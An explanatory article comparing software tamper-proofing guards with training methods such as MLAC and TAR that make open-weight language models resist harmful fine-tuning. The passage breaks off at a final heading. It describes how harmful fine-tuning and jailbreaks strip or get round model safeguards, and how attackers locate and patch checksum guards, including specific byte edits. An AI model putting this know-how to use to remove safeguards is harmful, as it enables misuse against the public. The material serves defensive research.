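# Runtime integrity checks and shaped loss landscapes: two ways to make tampering cause failure

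## What is tamper-triggered failure?

Tamper-triggered failure is a design in which an attempt to alter a computer program or an AI model either fails or makes the program or model fail. Ordinary software usually does this with a guard, a piece of code that checks other code in the program and responds if it has changed. Since 2022, machine-learning researchers have tried to get the same result in AI models without checking code, by training a model so that anyone who later trains it on harmful material either makes no progress or breaks the model. Such a model is called a self-destructing model.

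Both designs address the case where someone has a complete copy of a program or model, runs it on their own machine, and wants it to do what its maker tried to prevent.

### The attacker who holds a full copy

Most computer security deals with outsiders. In a "man-in-the-middle" attack, someone intercepts messages between two honest parties, and encryption solves much of the problem because the attacker controls only the channel. *A Taxonomy of Software Integrity Protection Techniques*, by Ahmadvand, Pretschner and Kelbert, contrasts this with the "man-at-the-end" attack, in which the attacker is the user. This attacker operates past the point where encryption ends and has full control of the software and the machine that runs it.

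Encryption doesn't protect a program from the person running it. InformIT's *What Is Surreptitious Software?*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Christian Collberg and Jasvir Nagra, gives the example of Doris, a developer who sells Axel a program containing something valuable, such as a licence check or a secret key. Doris could encrypt the program before selling it, but Axel has to be able to run it, so at some point the real instructions must exist in readable form on his computer. From then on "there is no limit to what he can do to it". Axel can study the code, watch it run in a debugger, or change it.

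The makers of open-weight AI models are in Doris's position. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the parameters that determine how it generates its outputs (*International AI Safety Report 2025*). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the controls that developers lose when they release a model's weights instead of keeping the model on their own servers. Filters that screen questions and answers are separate from the model, so users who run it on their own computers can leave them out. The developer cannot see who is using the model or for what, and cannot take it back. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads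 a month, because nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

Licences and lawsuits aside, that leaves the maker with whatever went into the copy before release. It isn't much to work with, and the literature on both sides is frank about it. Falcarin, Collberg and colleagues (2011), in *Software Protection*, tell software makers to assume an all-powerful adversary and to expect no protected program to survive for long in the wild. Collberg and Nagra describe the realistic goal as buying time: a game developer may be content with a few extra weeks free of piracy, since most of the money comes in just after release. Casper and colleagues likewise hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so that a defence can at best make the job onerous. (The few weeks that satisfy a game developer have no obvious counterpart here,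 though. Harmful uses of a model don't go out of date on the schedule of a game's sales.)

### Program code

A compiled program is a sequence of bytes that the processor reads as instructions. Each instruction has an address, which is its position in memory. A disassembler turns the bytes back into instructions a person can read, and any hex editor can overwrite the bytes.

A licence check might compare the key that the user typed with the right answer and jump to the main program if they match. On ordinary PC processors, the short form of "jump if equal" begins with the byte 74 (in hexadecimal), and the short form of "jump always" begins with EB. Changing that byte from 74 to EB makes the program accept every key. The attacker can make the change in the file on disk or in memory while the program runs. Ahmadvand and colleagues list these as separate attacks because a defence that inspects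 the file may miss a change in memory.

The edit is tiny and local, and it leaves the rest of the program's bytes and behavior unchanged. Guards are meant to make such an edit difficult, typically by computing a checksum (a single number derived from a block of bytes) and comparing it with a stored value.

### Weights and training

The code that runs a language model is short and generic. The model's abilities depend on its weights, which are numbers. Llama 2 7B, a small model used in many experiments on this subject, has about seven billion of them. An attacker can overwrite weights as freely as the bytes of a program, but they are unlabeled and no disassembler turns them into readable steps, so the standard way to change what a model does is to train it further.

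Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next word or word fragment, averaged over the training text. If the model gives the right word a probability of one half, the loss on that word is 0.69; at one in a hundred it is 4.6. The gradient is the direction in which a change of the weights makes the loss rise fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way, over and over:

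new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that sets how far each step goes. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model with new data, and harmful fine-tuning uses data meant to remove the model's safeguards or teach it a harmful task. This takes very little effort on an undefended model. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) describes an experiment in which ten harmful examples overrode many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety features, for about 20 cents in fees to OpenAI. Overriding the safeguards of Llama-2-Chat, whose weights are public, took similar effort.

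The loss landscape is a surface with one point for every possible setting of the weights, where the height of each point is the loss. Training moves the weights downhill on this surface. How easy that is depends partly on curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

A model with a single weight w and loss ½kw² shows why curvature matters. The loss is lowest at w = 0, its gradient is kw, and its curvature is k. One training step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηk)w. With k = 1 and η = 0.1, each step brings w 10% closer to 0. With k = 100 and the same learning rate, each step multiplies w by −9, so w overshoots 0 and lands nine times farther away on the other side. To make any progress, the trainer must lower the learning rate below 2/k, which is 0.02 here.

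With billions of weights, the curvature differs from one direction to another, and in plain gradient descent the most sharply curved direction limits the learning rate for all of them. If a second direction has curvature 1, each step at a learning rate just under 0.02 covers less than two per cent of the remaining distance in that direction. High curvature can therefore make training fail either by throwing the weights far off course or by forcing steps so small that the attacker gives up.

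A defender can use the fact that many different settings of the weights produce nearly the same behaviour, while the loss landscape around each can differ. One setting may lie on a gentle slope, where training on harmful data steadily lowers the loss on that data. Another may lie on a plateau, where such training makes little progress. At a third, changes that lower the loss on harmful data may raise it on everything else. Users who only run the model would notice little difference between these settings, but someone who tries to train it would.

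### Three outcomes called failure

The word "failure" covers different events in this literature, and they leave the attacker holding different things.

In software, the altered program stops or misbehaves. According to Falcarin and colleagues, it may repair itself, refuse to run, run but give wrong results, destroy objects in its environment, or "phone home" to alert the vendor. Self-repair is an exception, because it makes the tampering fail rather than the program. A crash is the simplest response, but Ahmadvand and colleagues think that terminating the program openly adds only weak security. Quieter responses give the attacker no obvious sign that a check has detected the change.

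The first self-destructing models, by contrast, keep working after an attack, but the harmful training makes no progress. The name comes from *Self-Destructing Models*, a 2022 workshop paper by Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues, inspired by mechanisms that keep adversaries from using tools for harmful purposes. (The 2023 version lists Peter Henderson first, and later work usually cites "Henderson et al.") The paper compares the released model with one whose weights are random. The attacker gets a fixed number of examples of the harmful task and fine-tunes both models as well as they can. If the released model does no better than the random one, the attacker gained nothing by downloading it. In a small demonstration, a model trained to resist one task came close to meeting this standard and could still do its intended job. "Self-destructing" is arguably a misnomer, since the model survives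 the attacker's failed attempt.

The name better fits later work, in which harmful fine-tuning makes the model lose its general abilities, an outcome called collapse. *CTRAP* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) aims to make the collapsed model output the word "error" whatever the input. The paper considers a company that fine-tunes its own model on data uploaded by customers, but the mechanism is in the weights and does not depend on the company monitoring the model.

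The same model can stall or collapse, depending on the attacker's learning rate. In *Self-Destructive Language Models*, Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) gave Llama 2 7B a defence of this kind, then fine-tuned it at several learning rates on categories of harm that the defence had not covered. At the lowest rate, 0.00002, the defended model scored 11.7% on a measure of harmfulness, against 27.1% for an undefended copy, and its average on tests of general ability hardly moved, from 50.9% to 49.7%. At ten times that rate, the undefended copy scored 77.5% for harmfulness and kept its general abilities, at 48.9%. The defended model fell to 26.6% on the ability tests, close to the 25% that guessing earns on a test with four options. Its harmfulness score was zero, probably more because it could no longer write informative answers than because it had regained any caution.

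The two designs also differ in what they treat as tampering. A guard that compares checksums responds to any change in the bytes it covers, whatever the motive. Makers of open-weight models mostly want people to fine-tune them for uses such as medicine or customer service, so a self-destructing model has to fail only when the training is harmful. Wang and colleagues report that theirs did. After fine-tuning on grade-school maths problems, for instance, the defended model got 17.3% right and the undefended one 18.8%.

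### Stripping and routing around

An attacker can attempt to defeat such a defence in two ways. They can strip it, which means removing or neutralising it while keeping the rest of the system intact, or they can route around it, which means leaving it in place and reaching their goal without triggering it.

Axel can do either with Doris's program. If he deletes the licence check, he has stripped the program. He can also resell the program with a licence password that he knows works, which Collberg and Nagra mention as an attack that involves no tampering. The check accepts the password and lets the user in, and a guard that watches over the check would detect no change to its code.

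Stripping the defence from an AI model would mean changing the weights so that harmful fine-tuning works normally again and the model keeps its abilities. The simplest way to bypass the defence is a jailbreak, a prompt worded so that the model produces what its safety training taught it to withhold. A jailbreak changes no weights, so it doesn't trigger a defence that takes effect only through training.

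The distinction matters because the remedies are different. Against stripping, a maker can hide the defence, multiply it, or entangle it with parts the attacker needs. These measures don't help against an attacker who never touches the defence. Kochberger, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2023) write that the strength of software protections is hard to measure partly because a man-at-the-end attacker can take so many different routes. A maker who tests one route learns little about the others.

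A guard is code at a particular address in the program. Even if the maker hides it well, an attacker who finds it can patch it out, that is, edit the program so that the guard no longer runs or no longer has any effect. A shaped loss landscape is a property of all the weights together, so there is no instruction to delete. This suggests that attackers will tend to remove guards but look for ways around shaped landscapes.

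This contrast between the two designs may be too simple. A shaped loss landscape has no single location to attack, but it could still be removed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, point out that one can rewrite a model's weights without changing what it computes and still change how it responds to training. Guards can check one another, so an attacker who finds one set of bytes to patch still has more to do. The kind of attack each design invites depends on how its mechanism works in detail.

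## How does a program detect that it has been changed?

A running program's instructions sit in memory as numbers, so one part of the program can read another part just as it would read a document or a photograph. A guard reads code this way to compute its checksum.

A typical guard has an address where its own instructions are stored, an input range of code that it reads, a reference value that it compares with the checksum of that code, and a response that it branches to if the two differ. Ahmadvand and colleagues divide such defences similarly, into monitoring, checking and responding, and add "hardening" for anything that protects the other parts from attack. They found six kinds of hardening in the literature, which suggests that the basic mechanism offers little protection on its own.

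Some guards read the program's file once, at the start, and others read the copy in memory while the program runs. Qiu, Yadegari and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Understanding Self-Checksumming Defenses in Software*, call these static and dynamic self-checksumming.

### A checksum over four bytes

Suppose a guard covers four bytes of code with the values 12, 7, 30 and 5. Before releasing the program, the developer adds them up and stores the total, 54, in the guard. Each time the guard runs, it does this:

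```
total = 0
for each byte in the range: total = total + byte
if total is not 54: go to the response
```

If an attacker changes the 7 to a 9, the total is 56 and the guard fires. It would also fire if an attacker disabled the licence check by changing a byte from 74 to EB (116 to 235 in decimal), because the sum would rise by 119. A plain sum detects any change to a single byte.

The sum can miss two changes that cancel out. If the attacker changes the 7 to a 9 and the 5 to a 3, the total is still 54 and the guard detects nothing. Swapping the 12 and the 7 also leaves the total unchanged, even though the program depends on the order of its instructions.

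A slightly better checksum multiplies the running total by 3 before adding each new byte. The original bytes then give 12, 43, 159 and finally 482. Swapping the first two gives 392, and the pair of edits that left the plain sum unchanged gives 498, so this guard would catch both. But an attacker who knows the formula can still calculate another edit that restores the result. After changing the 7 to a 9, lowering the 30 to 24 brings the result back to 482.

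If one guard uses the plain sum and another uses the multiplying version on the same bytes, the attacker must satisfy two equations by adjusting two more bytes. For example, 12, 9, 22, 11 passes both checks. Each extra guard with its own formula adds another equation. The adjusted bytes are part of the program too, so the attacker has to find places where new values do no damage. A cryptographic hash would prevent this attack because it is designed so that nobody can feasibly find a second input with the same result. But it would need more code and run more slowly, and attackers can easily search for the fixed constants in common hashes.

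A better checksum doesn't help much if the attacker can replace the reference value, for example by writing 56 where the guard holds 54. *Guards for application in software tamperproofing*, a patent on the technique, describes a remedy in which the developer encrypts the reference value with a private key and puts only the matching public key in the program. The guard can decrypt the value and compare it, but an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid replacement. They can still attack the comparison itself, which is usually easier than defeating the checksum or the encryption.

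### Chang and Atallah's guards

An attacker can defeat a single guard as easily as a licence check, by changing one branch. In *Protecting Software Code By Guards*, Chang and Atallah (2001) therefore scatter many small guards through the program and have them check one another as well as the program's own code.

Their sample guard works on a processor register called ebp, which usually holds the address of the current function's working data. The guard subtracts the reference value from the register, then adds the protected code to it, four bytes at a time. If nobody has changed the code, the additions cancel the subtraction. With the small numbers used above and a register that starts at 1,000, the guard takes it down to 946 and back up to 1,000. If the 7 has become a 9, the register ends at 1,002, and the program looks for its data in the wrong place. (The arithmetic does the damage directly,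 so this guard has no comparison of checksums and no branch to a response.)

Other guards overwrite altered code with a clean copy stored elsewhere. When a guard makes the program fail instead, Chang and Atallah prefer a delayed failure to an immediate one.

Installing guards by hand would be tedious, because every change to the code changes the checksums. Chang and Atallah's system takes a finished Windows program and a script that specifies which guards should protect what. It picks guards from a database of templates, inserts them, fills in the start and end addresses of the code to check, then computes and writes in the reference values. Templates that do the same job contain different instructions, so an attacker can't find every guard by searching for one pattern. A random number also varies the layout from one installation to the next, so an attack on one copy may not work on another.

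Each guard used a 62-byte template and took up about 75 to 78 bytes, including the instructions that connected it to the program. The system fitted 25 guards into gzip, a file compressor, 70 into a disassembler and 144 into a video converter called avi2mpg without making any of the files larger.

The effect on speed depended on how often the guards ran. Chang and Atallah put guards at random places and measured each program twice, first letting a guard run whenever the program reached it and then limiting each guard to one run. These were the results with the largest number of guards they timed in each program:

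| Program | Guards installed | Guards reached in a typical run | Extra time, no limit | Extra time, one run each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 25 | 13 | 21.7% | 4.1% |
| Disassembler | 70 | 50 | 32.2% | 4.9% |
| avi2mpg | 136 | 12 | 5.7% | 0.7% |

Despite the very good results in the right-hand column, the protection is limited. A guard that runs once can't detect later changes in memory. Each guard also covered only 80 bytes, so even if none of the disassembler's 70 guards overlapped, they would have covered 5,600 bytes, or about 1.5% of a 376 KB file. That may be enough if the developer knows which code matters, since the system lets developers choose what to guard.

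Chang and Atallah also measured only size and speed. They write that, from experience, they believe guards are easy to install and hard to remove, but they report no trial in which anyone tried to remove them. Both were affiliated with Arxan Technologies, the company that licensed the patent. *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria* (2025) notes that researchers measure the overhead of software protections much more often than their strength.

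### Horne's testers

*Dynamic Self-Checking Techniques for Improved Tamper Resistance* (Horne, Matheson and colleagues, 2002) proposes a similar scheme with guards called testers. Each tester hashes a section of the code while the program runs. The sections overlap, so more than one tester reads the same byte.

The main difference is that Horne and colleagues give every section the same reference value. They reserve a small slot in each section for a number, the corrector, that makes the section's hash come out at that value. In the four-byte example, a fifth byte of 202 would bring the sum to 256, which is zero if the guard keeps only the last eight bits. Every guard can then test for zero, so the developer doesn't have to write a different reference value into each one. The method needs a hash that is easy to solve, so an attacker can calculate a compensating edit in the same way, although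 overlapping sections make that harder by adding equations.

Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji (2005), in *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance*, treat these two designs as the advanced examples of self-checking. They mention as advantages that the program can verify itself without relying on anything outside it and that a tool can add the checks automatically while building the program.

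### Finding a guard

An attacker has to find a guard before removing it. Ordinary programs execute their code but have little reason to read it. Qiu and colleagues recorded what seven popular open-source programs without guards did as they ran, including the file archiver 7-Zip and the video player VLC. In most of them, no instruction read or wrote any memory that the program also executed. Media Player Classic was an exception because it included a library that overwrites the beginnings of certain system functions.

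A guard has to read the program's code, and what it reads has to affect what the program does next, or the guard could not respond to tampering. A developer can disguise the guard's instructions or keep them encrypted until they run, but an attacker who controls the machine can record them as the processor executes them. Qiu and colleagues found every guard in test programs that contained up to fifty, by tracing values computed from code to the points where they changed the program's behaviour. They wrote those programs themselves, following published designs. Two companies that sell commercial protection declined to provide their tools, and one was worried about bad publicity.

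A recording shows only the guards that ran, which in a typical run of Chang and Atallah's avi2mpg was 12 out of 136. The other 124 would not protect that run. But an attacker who removed only the 12 that were recorded might release a cracked copy that worked in testing and then failed when a user tried a different feature.

Attackers can also look for guards without running the program. Software developers reuse code, and reused code has recognisable features. Suo, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *ARAP*, built a tool that looks for defences against runtime analysis and tampering in Android apps. It combines 1,515 small features, such as calls to particular system functions, into 175 "fingerprints", each of which indicates a particular kind of check. They applied it to 117,171 apps and found at least one type of defence in 99.6% of the benign apps and 97.0% of the malicious ones. (Those figures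 also count defences such as checks for a debugger, so they don't tell us how many apps checksum their own code.)

The connections between pieces of code can also reveal guards. Ahmadvand and colleagues cite an argument that protection code usually has only weak links to the rest of the program, so it may stand out on a map of the jumps between pieces of code. They found no study of how hard guards are to discover in general.

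### Patching a guard out

An attacker who finds an ordinary guard can change its branch so that the program always continues normally, or overwrite the guard with instructions that do nothing. The rest of the program still works because it doesn't use anything the guard computes.

Developers can make a guard harder to separate from the program it protects. Chang and Atallah suggest mixing the guard's instructions with the program's so that an attacker who knows roughly where a guard is still can't tell which instructions to remove. Qiu and colleagues describe a related effect in programs protected with Themida, a commercial tool that translates parts of a program into instructions for a custom virtual machine. The machine's emulator may use the same few instructions for many different decisions, so an attacker who changes a branch there to disable a guard also changes every other decision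 that uses that branch.

The other obstacle is that patching a guard changes its bytes, which another guard may be checking. Suppose guard A checks guard B, and B checks guard C. Someone who wants to patch out C must also patch out B, and therefore A. Nothing checks A, so they can start there and remove one guard at a time, running the program after each edit to see if it still works. If C also checks A, the chain becomes a cycle, and they must patch out all three guards together to remove any one of them.

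Chang and Atallah extend this to networks in which a path of checks leads from every guard to every other. They expect the work of an attack to grow in proportion to the number of guards. That seems right for someone who has to find the guards by hand, but automated searches weaken the argument. An attacker can make all the edits to the file before starting the program, so the editing is fairly easy. The hard part is making sure that the list of guards is complete, because a single missed guard can undo the rest of the work. With a complete list, disabling fifty guards takes more edits than disabling one but may not take much more thought.

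### The bytes a guard protects

A guard compares the checksum of the code it reads with the expected value, so it doesn't need a list of known attacks. Any change to that code that is still there when the guard runs will trigger it, unless the change happens to preserve the checksum. This is true whether the change comes from a person with a hex editor, a debugger, a virus that writes to the program's memory, a disk error, or the vendor's own update. The vendor therefore has to recompute the checksums whenever it changes protected code.

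That last condition still applies to recent work. *Tamper-Proofing with Self-Modifying Code* (Morse and Kozsik, 2026) describes a guard that rewrites its own checksum instructions as it runs, so that the next calculation depends on the results so far. The guard also times itself, because an attacker who imitates it in an emulator will probably be too slow. The basic version took about 7.9 times as long as ordinary code that computes the same result, though a more careful layout reduced the slowdown substantially. The paper also includes a machine-checked proof of security under stated assumptions about the platform.

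They state that the scheme detects lasting changes to the bytes it checksums and interference during the intervals it times. It misses code that an attacker injects elsewhere if those bytes stay intact, and changes that the attacker reverses before the next check. A guard also checks only the bytes it reads, which may differ from the bytes the processor executes. Wurster and colleagues' attack exploits this difference.

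## How can a model be trained to resist later harmful training?

A file of weights contains only numbers, so it can't run a checksum on itself. The attacker controls the code that fine-tunes the weights and can delete any check a developer adds to it. To make a model resist harmful fine-tuning, the developer therefore has to find, before release, weights from which such training works poorly.

One way to train a model to resist harmful fine-tuning is to attack it repeatedly during development. The developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on the harmful task, measures how well the attack worked, and adjusts the original so the same attack would work less well. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training how a model responds to training.

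### Training against a simulated attack

The procedure has one loop inside another. The inner loop is the simulated attack. It starts from the current weights, θ, and takes K ordinary fine-tuning steps on harmful data, which gives a series of attacked copies with weights θ₁, θ₂ and so on up to θ_K. The outer loop then changes θ to lower this quantity:

loss on the wanted task at θ − average loss on the harmful task at θ₁, …, θ_K

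The attacker's loss is subtracted, so lowering the total means raising that loss. The developer discards the attacked copies and starts again from the new θ, hundreds or thousands of times. The formula must include the wanted task because the outer loop could otherwise succeed by ruining the model. For example, weights full of noise resist tampering very well, but the model is useless.

The inner loop is needed because raising the harmful loss of θ itself, though simpler, doesn't ensure that the loss stays high after fine-tuning. Suppose model A has a harmful loss of 5, which falls to 1 after 16 steps of fine-tuning, while model B starts at 3 and falls only to 2.8. B is much safer a few minutes into an attack, but a developer who measures only the released model will choose A because its initial loss is higher.

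### Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring

In 2022, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues used this procedure, which they called Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC), to make the first self-destructing models. Their text classifier has a body, which turns text into internal features, and small output layers called heads, which turn the features into an answer. One head does the wanted task, and another, belonging to the simulated attacker, does the harmful one.

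The simulated attacker has to be competent, or the body may end up resisting only clumsy attacks. The outer loop changes the body to raise the attacker's loss, but it also changes the attacker's starting head and learning rate to lower that loss.

The developer wants the model to have a high loss on the harmful task, but on yes-or-no tasks a model with a high loss can also be useful to an attacker. If it always gives the right answer a probability of 1%, the attacker can simply reverse its answers. MLAC therefore lets the simulated attacker rescale or reverse the outputs before it measures the loss, so flipping the labels doesn't improve the outer loop's objective. This modestly improved the blocking.

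### Measuring the cost to the attacker

Henderson and colleagues define two kinds of cost, both by comparison with a model of the same design whose weights are random. The first concerns an attacker with little data. For n examples of the harmful task, the benefit of having the released model is:

best score after fine-tuning the released model − best score after fine-tuning the random model

"Best" means the best result the attacker finds in a fixed search over learning rates and other settings. If the released model reaches 80% accuracy with 20 examples and the random one reaches 65%, the benefit of starting from the released model is 15 percentage points. For an ideal self-destructing model, the average benefit over several values of n should be zero or less.

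With plenty of data, even the random model may learn the task, and the main benefit of a pretrained model is speed. The other definition therefore sets a target score and measures how much less computation it takes to reach that score from the released model than from random weights. Again, the ideal is zero or less. Henderson and colleagues define this measure but leave measuring it to future work.

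Both definitions are relative to a model that has not been trained on any text. A model can therefore meet the standard and still learn the harmful task, as long as it learns no better than that untrained model. Meeting the standard would be a major achievement for a large language model, because training one from scratch is so expensive, but it may mean little for a very small model and an easy task.

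### The experiment with biographies

The experiment used BERT-tiny, a miniature version of a 2018 language model, and biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. Henderson and colleagues wanted the model to recognise profession and tried to block it from recognising gender. They chose this as a demonstration, but point out that a government could use similar classifiers to identify people of a particular religion or sexual orientation.

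At first, the task was so easy that a randomly initialized model could identify gender with over 90% accuracy after ten examples, which left almost no room for pretraining to help. Henderson and colleagues therefore replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their" so that the model had to use subtler clues.

Henderson and colleagues ran 50,000 steps of MLAC and then attacked the resulting model. Each attacker got a limited number of labelled biographies and 50 trials to find the best learning rate, batch size, number of steps and choice of layers to leave unchanged. The attacker could also use the whole evaluation set to choose between trials, which someone short of data couldn't do in practice. They repeated the search six times with different random seeds and subsets of the data.

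At every amount of data tested, the blocked model learned to identify gender about as well as the random model did. This result depended on the length of the simulated attack. With no simulated steps, the method reduces to an older technique that only removes gender information from the released model's features, and it had no apparent effect once an attacker fine-tuned the model. With 16 simulated steps, performance on the harmful task was close to that of the random model, even though the real attackers took up to 1,000 steps.

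The model also kept its ability to recognise professions. Given a few examples, it learned that task better than an ordinary BERT-tiny, but its MLAC training had already included profession data, so the comparison favours MLAC.

This is good evidence that the inner loop matters, and that a short simulation can sometimes protect against a much longer attack. However, the attackers' biographies came from the same collection as the developer's, so the experiment didn't test whether the protection would carry over to different data. The developer also had to know the harmful task in advance and have examples of it. Henderson and colleagues left attacks with add-on layers to future work. They acknowledge that an attacker could escape the block by resetting part of the network, though the network would lose some of what it learned in pretraining.

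### Tampering Attack Resistance

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, using a method they called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It was mainly meant to stop an attacker from restoring knowledge of biological, chemical or computer security that could help someone make weapons. They assumed the attacker might fine-tune for around 500 steps but wouldn't spend a large fraction of the model's original training cost.

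MLAC did not transfer well to this setting. When Tamirisa and colleagues adapted it, training diverged until they capped the loss, and the resulting model had lost much of its general knowledge. They also found that maximising the attacker's loss made that loss spike for the first few steps of the simulated attack and stay low afterwards, so the defence would delay an attacker only briefly.

TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked copy's predictions, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible next words. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 words and word fragments, so the entropy is highest when each has the same probability, at the natural logarithm of 128,256, or about 11.76. The ordinary loss has no maximum, so a few very wrong predictions can raise the average without limit. With entropy as the target, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high throughout the simulated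 attack.

The outer loop of TAR lowers this total:

λ × (negative entropy of the attacked copy on hazardous text) + (loss on ordinary text + change in internal activations on ordinary text)

The activations are the numbers that pass between the model's layers, and keeping them close to their original values helps preserve general abilities. The factor λ sets the weight given to resistance. Raising it from 1 to 4 lowered the average biosecurity score after attacks from 39.9% to 35.2%, but also lowered the general knowledge score from 62.5% to 54.7%.

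Before training the model against simulated attacks, the developer applies an ordinary safeguard that pushes the activations for hazardous text towards random values. The safeguard does more to lower the model's score before an attack, while the simulated attacks do more to keep it low afterwards. With the safeguard alone, the model scored 27.3% on biosecurity questions before an attack and 61.6% afterwards. With the simulated attacks alone, it scored 47.3% before and 35.5% afterwards, so an attacker's fine-tuning would on average have made it worse at the subject.

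Each simulated attack took 64 steps, and the outer loop ran 750 times for biosecurity and the other subjects. TAR uses two shortcuts to keep the computation manageable. It measures the entropy at several points along one attack instead of running a separate attack of each length. It also approximates the outer loop's gradient. Computing that gradient exactly requires working out how a small change in the starting weights would alter every later step of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed displacement, takes the gradient at the point where the attack ends, and applies it to the starting weights.

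The one-weight model with loss ½kw² shows what this approximation leaves out. One attack step with learning rate η moves w to (1 − ηk)w, so the loss after the attack is ½k(1 − ηk)²w². At w = 1, the exact gradient of this loss is k(1 − ηk)², while the approximation gives k(1 − ηk). With k = 1 and η = 0.1, these are 0.81 and 0.9, which is close enough. With k = 100 and the same η, they are 8,100 and −900, so the approximation has the wrong sign. The approximation works only when the curvature is low enough relative to the attacker's learning rate.

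### TAR's own tests

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the biosecurity model against 26 attackers and the chemical and cybersecurity models against 24 each. The attackers differed in their data, learning rate, batch size and optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into steps), and by default they fine-tuned for 500 steps. The four-option multiple-choice questions covered expert knowledge related to each hazard rather than the hazardous details themselves. The table also gives results for LLMU, the most resistant of the four other methods in the main comparison. LLMU trains a model to forget the subject but simulates no attacks.

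| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | LLMU after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

After the attacks, TAR's scores on the hazardous subjects were much closer to the 25% expected from guessing than to the undefended model's scores. Even before any attack, TAR lowered general-knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points.

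These after-attack scores are averages, and an attacker needs only one method that works. If 22 of the 26 biosecurity attacks had left the model at 28.8% and four had restored the full 70.5%, the average would still be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues report weak spots. TAR's resistance varied against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, and against some learning rates outside the simulated range. Only two attackers in each subject used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, so it has little weight in the averages, even though it is a cheap and popular way to fine-tune large models.

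TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After ten training passes over 541 conversations in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on ordinary Llama 3. Before this training, the TAR model was easier to jailbreak than ordinary Llama 3 (31.4% compared with 14.7%), and its conversation score had dropped from 8.1 to 6.3.

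Tamirisa and colleagues tested harmless fine-tuning in one case, and it still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. They warn, however, that users must keep hazardous material out of their training data or may end up with a poor model.

The defence's developers obtained all these results in the early years of this research. Independent tests of TAR have since been much less favourable, as a later section describes.

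### How far the protection extends

The weak spots suggest that TAR protects best against attacks similar to those it simulated. For biosecurity, TAR simulated six attacks, combining three kinds of data with two learning rates, 0.00002 and 0.00004. All six changed every weight in the model and used the same optimiser. The protection extended to some other optimisers and to hazardous text that TAR had never used, but it was less reliable against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains small add-on matrices.

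Attacks that combined harmless and hazardous text in successive stages had broken earlier versions of TAR. Adding a simulated attack of this type to the training lowered the model's biosecurity score after the two-stage attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attackers from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues take this as a sign that developers can patch particular weaknesses. That seems right, but developers can patch a model only before releasing it, and later attackers may use a method that the developers didn't simulate.

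The order of the training examples also affected the test results. A bug in a software library had caused the first tests of TAR to reuse orders from the simulated attacks. After fixing it, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, then varied between runs.

Simulating longer attacks during training makes the protection last longer. When Tamirisa and colleagues raised the number of simulated steps from 8 to 64, the attacker's loss stayed high for longer. Kang, Park and Ahn (2026), in *Beyond User-Side Defenses*, found a sharper contrast in an image generator trained to spoil edits of pictures that carry a faint protective pattern. The attacker fine-tuned part of the model to ignore the pattern. With simulated attacks of three to five steps, the protection was gone after one pass through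 the attacker's 73 paintings, as it was with no simulation. When they also simulated a longer attack once per training epoch, the protection lasted beyond 20 passes. However, the model reproduced ordinary images less faithfully, and Kang and colleagues did not try to design an attack against this particular defence. They describe the gain as "a delay on a single consumer GPU, not security".

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents PATCHER, a way to simulate long attacks on language models with less compute. It runs one long attack, records the total change in the weights, and adds that change to the model during many successive defensive updates. Each update trains the model to give safe answers both with and without the change.

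The paper also derives a limit on the relative error in the gradient that the developer uses. For small learning rates, the error is at most about

η × [M₋T + M₊G(T − S)]

where T is the number of steps in the real attack, S is the number in the simulated one, η is the learning rate, M₋ and M₊ limit the curvature of the harmful and safe losses, and G limits the size of the harmful gradient relative to the safe one. Lengthening the simulation until S equals T removes the second term. The first term comes from treating the attack as a fixed displacement, and it grows with the length of the real attack however long the simulation is. This is an upper limit, so a longer simulation doesn't guarantee a smaller error, and the derivation assumes that the developer simulates the attack with the attacker's own data.

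That assumption is strong. After an attack with one harmful dataset, a small model defended by PATCHER complied with 18.2% of the requests in a standard test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. After an attack with another dataset, the figures were 71.4% and 76.1%. A developer can simulate more attack steps but can't control which data an attacker uses.

### No detector in the released weights

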